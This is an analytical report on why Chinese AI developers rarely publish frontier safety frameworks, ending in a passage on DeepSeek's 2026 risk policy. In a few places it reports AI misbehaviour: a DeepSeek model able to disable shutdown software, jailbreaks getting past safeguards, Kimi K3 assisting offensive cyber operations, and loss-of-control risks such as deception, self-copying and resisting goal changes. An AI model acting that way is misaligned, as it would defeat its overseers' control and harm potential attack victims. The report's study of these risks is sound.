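By spring, CAICT had not yet tested for the full range of frontier risks. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT invited companies to register for the next round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The categories included coding models, smartphones and agents, but covered only part of the new benchmark. AI Safety in China could not tell when CAICT would test for the remaining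 frontier risks.

The certificates help explain the absence of published frameworks. A company that takes part gets a certificate from a state institute to show customers, while its bad results may stay anonymous. Publishing its own safety thresholds would earn it no certificate, and critics could quote them against it.

CAICT's January 2026 report used a benchmark from CAICT's own industry alliance as its example of content-safety testing, but its examples of testing against capability thresholds came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and METR. A Chinese reader could conclude that using such thresholds was a practice of foreign companies.

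### The shelved AI law

A national AI law could have defined companies' obligations to the public. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. It dropped the draft from its 2025 plan, which mentioned only legislation to support the healthy development of AI. In spring 2026 it was still unclear whether or when a comprehensive law would appear.

Legal scholars have continued to write their own draft laws. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined a fourth version of its model law, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess extreme risks and take technical measures against them. A second group, at China University of Political Science and Law, has called for safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for such risks. Several people now work with both groups, so the groups' proposals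 may be converging.

Neither group writes the law, and a company could monitor and assess risks without publishing anything, which California's law would not allow. Still, if China required companies to assess extreme risks, they would have to do most of the work that a framework involves.

The delay somewhat weakens the explanation that companies were waiting for a law. In 2024 a company could reasonably say that it didn't want to publish a policy it might soon have to rewrite. After the 2025 plan appeared, it no longer knew what it was waiting for or how long it would have to wait.

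### Ethics committees and the seven-member rule

China's ethics rules come closest to dictating who inside a company should decide. They require some AI companies to form a committee of at least seven people, though this is often described as a requirement for AI companies in general. The seven-person minimum comes from general rules on research ethics that took effect in December 2023, before the AI-specific measures of March 2026. Under the general rules, an organisation that works on AI must set up a committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee must include experts in the technology, ethics and law, and at least one member from outside the organisation.

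Such a committee can refuse to approve a project, so it could provide the fourth part of a frontier safety framework, the rule about who may approve a release. DeepSeek now gives its own ethics committee such a role. But the general rules set no capability threshold, so the committee's seven members, however conscientious, would have to decide case by case, and outsiders would not learn how they had decided.

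### The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

A Chinese company that wanted thresholds could have taken them from a domestic source, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds models, released the framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, and version 2.0 followed.

The framework sets two kinds of threshold for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Red lines mark outcomes that a developer must not allow, and yellow lines give early warning that a model is getting close to them. If a model is below the yellow line, the developer can release it as usual and continue to monitor it. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. Once a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends its development or deployment.

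The domestic commitments contain no such promise to halt. The laboratory also tested the method on roughly 20 Chinese and Western models and described the results in a report of about 100 pages. No model crossed a red line, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also reached the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the report's priorities and results resembled those of Western researchers.

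The framework's existence rules out the strongest form of the state explanation, that Beijing objected to published red lines. If it had, a laboratory that depends on its support would hardly have announced them at the government's main AI conference. The work did not harm the laboratory's standing either. Eight months later, TC260 chose the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, to chair its safety working group.

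The laboratory's framework is weaker evidence that a company could easily have published one, because the laboratory doesn't depend on selling access to its models and would lose less than Moonshot or Zhipu if it had to delay a release. Companies may also have seen the framework as a sign that the state-backed institutes were already handling the subject.

The framework has had some influence on at least one company. In 2026, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, which had helped write the framework, to assess V4 Pro, and the areas tested closely matched those in the framework.

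### Official warnings and the reading of 102 texts

China's leaders have grown more outspoken about severe risks. The government's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. The standards committee TC260 repeated these phrases almost word for word in version 3.0 two months later.

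The state's warnings about AI have not included a request to slow development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime, but that Beijing rejected American calls for slower development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown. TC260 describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

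SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion from a larger body of material, 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. The title of its paper, *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, sums up its view. Such texts are good evidence of what people in the Chinese debate are willing to argue in public, but they can't show what regulators tell companies in private, where, according to the state explanation, the important conversations happen.

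Officials may become stricter in their private conversations with developers. Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models and might bar the public release of some future models. If this happens, officials will make the release decisions that a frontier safety framework leaves to the company. A developer that expects this has a fairly good reason to keep its own thresholds vague.

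### Whether central guidance can replace company policies

A harsh reading is that Chinese companies have been passive. They had TC260's warnings from 2024 and the Shanghai red lines from 2025, and nobody stopped them from writing a policy. The Future of Life Institute leaned towards this view when it credited the companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation.

But developers have also taken some steps without waiting for instructions. DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment, and Tencent removed risky material from its training data. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains agents at a Chinese laboratory told visitors that the team took some of its cues on safety from METR and similar Western institutions. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that companies don't look only to Beijing for guidance.

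The more generous reading is that China is pursuing the same goal in a different way. Officials define the risks, standards committees turn them into tests, and regulators deal with companies directly. This approach has an advantage, because a company can rewrite its own framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient, as several American developers did with their promises to pause, but would find it much harder to change an order from the Cyberspace Administration.

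The route works only if somebody runs the tests and someone who can stop a release sees the results. By mid-2026 there was little sign that either was happening. Chinese rules did not require dangerous-capability evaluations, and CAICT had not published results for most frontier risks. A contributor to ChinaTalk thought that the government did not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological abilities, and noted that Moonshot had released its powerful Kimi K3 apparently without close scrutiny. Officials may have examined the model privately, but no rule required them to.

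So a modest version of the explanation holds up. The state gave companies a private channel they probably considered sufficient and no reason to publish. But it did not ask them to stay silent, and it had not built a working substitute for the policies they didn't write. The explanation also doesn't easily account for DeepSeek, which published its policy eleven weeks after version 3.0 appeared. The new guidance may have encouraged the company, but the other eight developers had it too.

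Private reporting also fails to inform users abroad. A hospital in Brazil or a software company in Germany can download a Chinese model's weights within minutes of their release, but it can't find out what the developer told the Cyberspace Administration about the model.

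## Whether reputation abroad gives developers a reason to publish

Chinese developers may also have had little to gain abroad from publishing a frontier safety framework. Their foreign customers choose models mainly on price and performance, and the American politicians who want to restrict those models object mostly to things a framework would not change. This explanation is fairly strong for the period up to mid-2026, but DeepSeek's behaviour since then suggests that at least one company cares how outsiders judge its safety.

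Reputation can lead a company to publish a safety framework only if an outside body criticises its safety record and customers, investors, staff or governments react in ways that make it lose money, people or access to a market. The company's managers must then believe that publishing a framework would recover what it has lost or prevent a loss it is about to suffer.

DeepSeek's safety has drawn plenty of criticism. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison. Future of Life Institute reviewers gave DeepSeek a failing grade in July 2026. Some of the criticism came from China. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's finding that DeepSeek's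 latest model had better controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down. The argument that reputation abroad gives developers a reason to publish is weaker in its later steps.

### Foreign customers

The most detailed evidence on customers comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The committees' Republican chairs, who wrote the report, had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They concluded that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. The chairs want businesses to stop using Chinese models, so their conclusion is more convincing than the same claim from a Chinese developer.

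According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

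Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", a phrase the House Homeland Security Committee quoted in a letter to him. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash's research lab had praised Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for beating the Anthropic models the lab had used before, at a lower cost. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that developers "from Japan to Africa" were building on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models for similar reasons.

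Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said that companies "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). This is a little harsh, because customers may be weighing only the risks they face themselves. Airbnb needs Qwen to answer guests correctly and keep their data private. If someone else used the same model to plan a biological attack, Airbnb would bear almost none of the harm, so it has little reason to ask Alibaba about capability thresholds.

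Many people who use these models can't react to a developer's safety record, because they don't know whose model they are using. The House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) noted that Anysphere had reportedly built Cursor's Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. A programmer who worries about Moonshot's safety record could use Composer 2 every day without knowing of its connection to Moonshot.

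Even if a customer did leave, the developer might lose very little. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Chan said that American companies earn far more directly from their models, while the Chinese approach wins users. Popularity can still attract investors and paying customers for a developer's hosted service, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judged it uncertain whether companies could turn open-weight adoption into lasting business success.

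NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That growth came before NIST published its own criticism, so it can't show that users ignored the criticism. But DeepSeek led a weekly count of model use in November 2026, more than a year after the criticism, so any damage from it didn't last.

Customers may gain more influence as developers start to charge for their models. The House chairs found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that signs a contract can ask for safety documents, which is hard to do when it only downloads the model.

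### American and allied governments

Governments can impose much larger losses. The House chairs recalled that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. They now want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

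A framework would answer few of the objections behind these measures. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the investigation's main subjects as the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and possible unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argued that the most significant risks come from China's political system, citing a 2017 law that obliges every Chinese organisation to support state intelligence work. Publishing a framework, however good, would not exempt DeepSeek from that law.

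| Objection | Would a framework help? |
|---|---|
| Chinese law can make companies assist the intelligence services | No |
| Users' data may reach China | No, though running the weights on local servers greatly reduces the risk |
| Models censor answers and repeat official narratives | No |
| Developers copied American models | No |
| Models lack guardrails against misuse | Partly, if it required protections that stay in the weights |
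| Open models give attackers strong cyber abilities | Yes, if the company withheld weights above a threshold |

The last two objections have become more pressing. When the House Select Committee on the CCP extended the investigation to DoorDash in July, it complained that Chinese models lacked guardrails against bad actors. In the joint report, the chairs cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They also cited public reports that an attacker had used a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026.

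Frontier safety frameworks exist to deal with dangers like these. But the proposed bans apply to all models developed in China, so a strict framework would not exempt a company. The chairs' call for systematic evaluation of Chinese models is more promising, because a company could improve its results by making its models safer.

Zhipu's experience gives companies another reason to doubt that publishing a framework would help them abroad. It signed the Seoul commitments, yet it is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it. Anthropic, an American company, had the highest-graded framework in the Future of Life Institute's index, but the Commerce Department still ordered it to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of the model's release in June 2026, citing national security.

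Chinese companies respond when foreign criticism threatens a specific loss. Zhipu and Alibaba have publicly denied American allegations that they support the Chinese military. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, and downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. The regulator had asked for particular changes and could restore access once DeepSeek made them. American critics of Chinese models have offered no such bargain over frontier safety.

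The European Union comes closest to giving developers a reason to publish. They can use its code of practice, which includes a safety framework, to show that they comply with its AI Act. But in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had taken no public position on the code. They may have thought European business was not worth the effort, or they may have been waiting to see how strictly the EU would enforce the Act.

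### Investors and staff

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and neither is known to have published its promised framework by then. Investors bought the shares anyway, so they evidently did not require a framework.

The listings alone do not show whether the companies warned investors about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A specific warning would suggest that their lawyers thought shareholders might care about severe risks. But it would fall well short of a framework, because a prospectus describes how events could hurt the company and need not include the conditions under which the company would hold back a dangerous model.

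DeepSeek had less need to please investors until recently. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, wrote in April that the company was reportedly seeking outside money for the first time, to keep its staff and buy more computing power. On 19 November Yicai reported that 31 backers had emerged for a funding round of about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion), but was unsure whether the deal had closed. DeepSeek published its risk policy two weeks later.

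There is no public sign that DeepSeek's new investors asked for a policy, and they probably could not have forced one on its founder, Liang Wenfeng, because he reportedly kept control. The timing still suggests that they may have influenced the decision, since new investors often ask how a company manages its risks.

Pressure from staff is even less evident. The Future of Life Institute found no published whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, and some of its reviewers noted that DeepSeek and Zhipu had no reported whistleblowing cases. Employees may well raise concerns in private, but those concerns do little harm to a company's reputation abroad if nobody outside hears about them.

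### Who answered the 2026 survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey is a small test of how much companies care what AI safety groups abroad think of them. The Institute emailed 35 questions to nine companies on 20 April 2026. Zhipu answered, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not.

Two of the three Chinese companies therefore did not answer, compared with two of the other six. If the four companies that did not answer had been picked at random from the nine, they would have included at least two of the Chinese companies about 40% of the time, so the survey is very weak evidence that Chinese companies are less likely to answer.

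Not responding was more closely related to low grades. The three companies that failed the index overall (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) were among the four that did not respond. The Institute acknowledged, however, that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

Zhipu got little visible reward for answering the survey. It scored 0.88 out of 4.3 overall, while Alibaba scored 0.87 without responding, and Zhipu's grade fell from a D to a D-. Its answers may have prevented a worse result, but they also put on record that it had no framework and no outside testing. A manager at DeepSeek could reasonably conclude from this that the next survey was not worth answering.

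### DeepSeek's outside assessment and the start-ups

DeepSeek later voluntarily disclosed more by commissioning Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro. In *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, Stan (2026) told an international technology audience that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. DeepSeek would probably not have commissioned work that brought this kind of publicity if it did not care about its reputation.

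It is much less clear whose opinion DeepSeek had in mind. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, a Chinese group had criticised DeepSeek's latest model in October, and TC260 had strengthened its guidance on frontier risks in September. The assessment and the policy could have been meant to reassure Chinese officials and investors as much as foreign users. They are good evidence that DeepSeek values a reputation for safety, but weak evidence that pressure from abroad is the reason.

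*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, lists three Zhipu employees and five people from Concordia AI as its contributors. Their work does not commit Zhipu to following the framework, and the company is not known to have adopted it as its own policy. If it has, Zhipu would have a strong claim to be the second of the leading Chinese developers to have a published framework.

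Foreign pressure might also help explain SemiAnalysis's finding that start-ups published safety results about three times as often as large companies. Tencent and Alibaba have huge businesses in China, while a start-up may depend more on its standing with developers abroad. But the release counts do not show where any company's users are. Spending figures show little about this either, because companies such as Airbnb use the models without paying the developer.

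The simple version of this theory is hard to accept because Alibaba is one of the large companies, yet its Qwen models are among the most popular Chinese models abroad. Chan noted that they had overtaken Meta's Llama. Alibaba published results for a larger share of its releases than the other three large companies, as the theory would predict, but the counts are too small to tell whether this was due to foreign users or one team's habit of publishing.

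## How competition in open-weight models affects commitments to withhold

A frontier safety framework usually commits a company to withhold a model that crosses a threshold, and that commitment costs more for a company that attracts users by giving its models away. OpenAI can host a dangerous model behind guardrails and still earn money from it. An open-weight developer can't rely on guardrails, and if it withholds the weights, a rival may release an equally strong model. This competition is a fourth possible explanation for the missing frameworks.

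Moonshot faced the choice in July 2026. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 23 July the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published early findings on the model's hacking abilities in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from helping with offensive operations. Moonshot released the weights anyway. It had about four days to change its mind after the findings came out, but it is not known to have published any rule on which test results would lead it to withhold the weights.

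Withholding a model might also have delayed access to similar capabilities only briefly, since another developer may release something comparable before long. Import AI (2026) relayed the British institute's estimate that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast from the week of K3's launch, staff writer Lily Ottinger imagined how people in China would reason if American models were already further ahead: "this isn't us opening the floodgates, the floodgates are open". Her colleague Aqib Zakaria added that each week of delay costs a company money, because it has to earn what it can from a model before the next one replaces it. Both were speculating about a future model, but their reasoning applies to any company deciding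 whether to promise a halt.

### Why Chinese developers release their weights

A shortage of computing power is one reason Chinese developers release their models' weights. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese laboratories have struggled to serve all their users. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Chan, the Brookings specialist, told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets a developer use the capacity "that other people have invested in and built up". Outside companies host and distribute the model, while Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access. Chan did not think the chip restrictions fully explained the Chinese preference for open weights.

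Competition between Chinese companies has also pushed them towards openness. Baidu's chief executive was one of the country's most vocal defenders of proprietary models until the company released ERNIE 4.5 as an open model in June 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek loosened their licences. Stanford HAI found that Alibaba had limited some Qwen2.5 models to research in 2024, and that DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3. In 2025 both companies released stronger models under licences that allow almost any use. A developer that now promised to keep its best weights private would be going against the market trend.

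The companies earn money from open models in different ways. Alibaba can sell cloud computing to businesses that adopt Qwen. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud of their own, so they work with other providers, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on public-sector clients' premises. By one count from March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had added versions of DeepSeek's models to their systems.

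Many researchers also want to release their work. Releasing it gives them credibility with foreign colleagues, and some feel they should give back because they learned from open-source software. Ottinger heard researchers in China say of openness, "this is in our blood". A manager who proposed to withhold a model might therefore meet resistance from the staff who built it as well as from the sales department.

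The Chinese government has encouraged openness since at least its 2017 AI development plan. In July 2025 it made open-source AI part of its international programme, and a year later, in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". The government has provided most of its support through talent, infrastructure and a favourable environment rather than direct subsidies for open models. DeepSeek appears to have risen with little or no direct state help.

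Zakaria read Xi's speech as a signal to laboratories that wanted to close their models. Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, doubted that Xi had gone as far as calling closed models bad. Alibaba opened its next flagship model in August but kept its successor closed in November, so it evidently did not treat the speech as an order.

The support may not last either. Stanford HAI warned that a serious accident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open models quickly. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It is unclear how such rules would apply to a general model that can do both and that anyone abroad can download.

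### What a promise to withhold might cost

A small calculation shows why the wording of a promise matters. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose releasing the weights of a new flagship model is worth 100 to a company, and the model has a 20% chance of crossing the company's threshold for withholding it. If it does, the company withholds it, a rival releases a similar model, and the company loses 80% of the value. The expected loss from the promise to withhold is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16.

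The company could instead promise to withhold the model only when no rival open model is as strong. Users would then have no equally good open model to switch to, so suppose the loss falls to 0.2, which makes the expected cost 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. The third row of the table is for a company that hosts its model and can release it behind guardrails after a short delay.

| Promise | Chance of crossing the threshold | Share of value lost | Expected cost |
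|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights whatever rivals do | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Withhold them only if no rival open model is as strong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Delay a hosted model until it has guardrails | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |

Each of these numbers is a simplification. The value of 100 is the same for every model, but a model capable enough to be dangerous is probably also the one customers want most. If that model were worth 200, the loss from the strict promise would be 32. The figure also combines money, reputation and the goodwill of researchers, which a company would not lose at the same rate.

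The 0.2 chance depends on where the company sets its threshold. If the company set it high enough to reduce the chance to 0.01, the loss from the strict promise would be less than 1, but the promise would protect almost nobody. The calculation's most serious omission is probably that it covers only one release, so it understates the loss from the strict promise. Once a company's flagship has crossed a threshold, the next one probably will too, so a strict promise could end open flagship releases altogether unless the company found a protection that stays in the weights.

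However, the loss of 0.8 applies only if a rival is certain to release. If the chance were even, and the loss were 0.2 when no rival released, the average loss would be 0.5 and the promise would cost 10. The company might also earn something by offering the withheld model through its own service, or it might remove the dangerous ability and release the rest.

For the conditional promise, the 0.2 loss may be too low, because a company that withheld what would be the strongest open model would give up a rare chance to win users. But the promise would apply less often than the calculation assumes. If a rival's model were already as strong half the time, the chance of having to withhold would fall to 0.1 and the cost to 2. Someone would still have to decide what "as strong" means, since a rival's model might match the company's at hacking but be much worse at biology.

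A company gives up little by making the conditional promise, partly because the promise gives less protection. If every company made and kept it, none would be the first to release a model above the threshold. But after one careless release, all the others could release comparable models without breaking their promises.

The sums also leave out any benefit to the company, such as avoiding regulation or a scandal, and all harm to other people. A company that valued those benefits at 10 would reject the strict promise and accept the conditional one. So competition gives companies a stronger reason to publish weak frameworks, with exceptions for what rivals do, than to publish nothing.

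### Meta's framework for open releases

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was the best-known American developer of open-weight models. The framework covers both open and hosted releases. Meta says it will not release a model that would significantly help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack until it has reduced the risk. It says it will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an attack if it can't reduce the risk.

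The word "uniquely" makes Meta's promise to stop development partly conditional, because a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack that other tools already make possible. This is close to the less demanding promise in the calculation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later listed Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so Meta may not have wanted to keep even this conditional promise.

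Meta therefore shows that open-weight developers can publish frameworks. It is a less useful guide to what Moonshot or Zhipu could commit to, because Meta earns its money from advertising and can delay a model without endangering the company. NVIDIA, which also releases open models and has published a framework, earns most of its money from chips. OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but keep their most capable ones on their own servers, so they give up little by promising to withhold weights.

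The same reasoning should apply to Tencent and Alibaba. Both have large businesses outside AI models and could withstand a delayed release about as easily as Meta could, yet reviewers have found no framework from either.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months after K3, Moonshot made a small sacrifice for safety but did not promise to withhold anything. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised on its Kimi blog to release the full weights by 4 November. It had removed cyber-related material from the training data but kept general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further with its open releases.

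Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the effect. The company gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. To pass, the model had to get its own code running on the target within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds results for two other models:

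| Model | Share of tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points that further training would otherwise have added. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so Moonshot had only slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability.

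The comparison with DeepSeek fits the competition explanation closely. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's open model on this test, but would have beaten it without the cuts. A company worried about losing users to rivals would have good reason to give up just enough ability to avoid releasing the most dangerous open model. However, Moonshot may not have aimed to land just behind DeepSeek, and its test may not rank the models correctly.

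According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by arguing that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a weaker standard than a comparison with other open models, because a closed model still has its developer's guardrails. The permitted level of capability would also rise with every new closed model, so Moonshot might never have to withhold a model as long as it stayed a few months behind.

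Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that is rarely reviewed for security. This is a serious argument for release, and a framework could include it, but it would be more convincing if the company said how much help to attackers would outweigh the help to defenders.

The cuts do not seem to have hurt the model's ordinary usefulness much. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, a company can sometimes meet a threshold while losing far less than the 16 in the calculation, by changing a model before release instead of withholding it. Better protection might require much deeper cuts, which could cause larger losses.

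TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available. By then Moonshot had named a risk, stated a principle for release and published the measurements behind it. Moonshot has come closer to a framework than most of its Chinese competitors. But this material appeared in a launch post, covered one risk, and is not known to have included a fixed threshold or a rule on who decides.

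### Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights, though it still planned to open smaller Qwen4 models. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the Max line had no open models until Qwen3.8-Max in August. Alibaba was therefore returning to its older practice after one exception, which is a smaller change than *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) suggests when it contrasts the launch with earlier Qwen flagships.

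A company with its own data centres may earn more from a closed model than from an open one, so Alibaba's decision to withhold its best weights less than two weeks after Moonshot had released a strong rival doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation. Alibaba evidently didn't expect to lose 80% of the model's value. It sells Qwen4-Max through its cloud service and its own apps, at $1.50 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), 25% less than it charged for its previous flagship.

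Safety may have played some part in Alibaba's decision to withhold the Max weights. Alibaba removed data meant to improve attack skills, kept data for defensive work such as repairing software, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But it did not mention releasing the weights in its announcement, so it did not present withholding them as a safety decision. If commercial reasons alone were enough, the decision is little evidence of what Alibaba would do with a dangerous model that was more profitable to release.

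Alibaba can't easily argue that competition forces it to release the weights of every flagship model, since it has just withheld those of Qwen4-Max. It could write the same choice into a framework as a rule for models above a threshold, and the rule would constrain it little whenever it already meant to keep a model closed. It might still prefer to stay free to open the next flagship, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max.

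### ByteDance and other developers of closed models

Competition in open weights does not seem to be the main reason for the missing frameworks, because companies with closed models do not appear to have published them first. ByteDance hosts its flagship models, so it could promise to add guardrails above a threshold, or to delay a launch, without giving up a strategy of free release, but it has no known framework. Baidu kept its strongest models closed until mid-2025 and did not publish a framework in those years.

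A defender of the explanation could reply that ByteDance isn't fully closed. Stanford HAI includes it among the companies pursuing open models, and it released the weights of the smaller Seed-OSS in 2025. Its managers may want to keep the option of doing the same with a flagship model later. That would be a weak reason not to publish a framework, because a framework can set one rule for hosted models and a stricter one for open weights.

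ByteDance counts against the explanation, though one company can't settle the matter. Its silence is easier to explain by what Chinese law requires. After talking with researchers in China, Ottinger thought that laboratories would make their models exactly as safe as the law required and give safety no further thought. That would apply to both open and closed developers.

Evidence from the Seoul signatories supports the explanation somewhat more strongly. Of the eight without a framework in METR's list, at least six have released major models as open weights: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute. Closed flagship models were more common among the twelve with frameworks, though Meta and NVIDIA were clear exceptions. Releasing open weights may have made the promise harder to keep. But many of the six also trail the leading developers or have less money,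 and either could have the same effect.

DeepSeek is the hardest case to explain by competition. Free release is central to the company's identity, so a promise to withhold should be harder for it to make than for almost any of its Chinese competitors. Yet it was the first of the nine to publish a policy that requires a committee's approval for some open-weight releases.

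## DeepSeek's systemic risk policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's policy lets the company release the weights of many models much as before. Only models that match or beat the strongest open model in a dangerous field receive closer scrutiny. The 12-page summary in the Transparency Center on its website has all four parts of a frontier safety framework. However, DeepSeek sets its thresholds by what other companies have already released, so a model can become easier to release even if it is no safer.

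### The four risks and how DeepSeek tests for them

DeepSeek aims the policy at risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", according to the technology site IT之家, meaning abilities that can do both good and serious harm. It names four:

- cyberattacks, which AI makes easier for people with little skill
- chemical and biological risks, including help with designing weapons
- harmful manipulation, or using persuasion and deception to change what people believe or do on a large scale
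- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

The list of loss-of-control risks in the Beijing News's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) includes a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and building other AI models on its own. The list is a large change from DeepSeek's earlier statement on its training methods, which mentioned neither cyberattacks nor biological weapons.

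Before a release, DeepSeek evaluates the model in each area. As 程 reported, staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned channel would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Yicai reported that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. If a capable model rarely deceives anyone, that is somewhat reassuring about loss of control. It is much less reassuring about someone who downloads the weights to plan an attack, because that person already intends harm and can retrain the model to cooperate.

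Staff then record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain those estimates are and why, and how much the release would add to the risk, alone and combined with other releases. The combined effect could matter a good deal, since many small increases in risk might add up to a large one.

### Tiers L1 to L3

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open models and the leading closed ones, and assigns it a separate tier in each risk area. A model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tiers, because a model that is mediocre on average could still be the best in the world at hacking.

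| Tier | The model's level in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before opening the weights |
|---|---|---|
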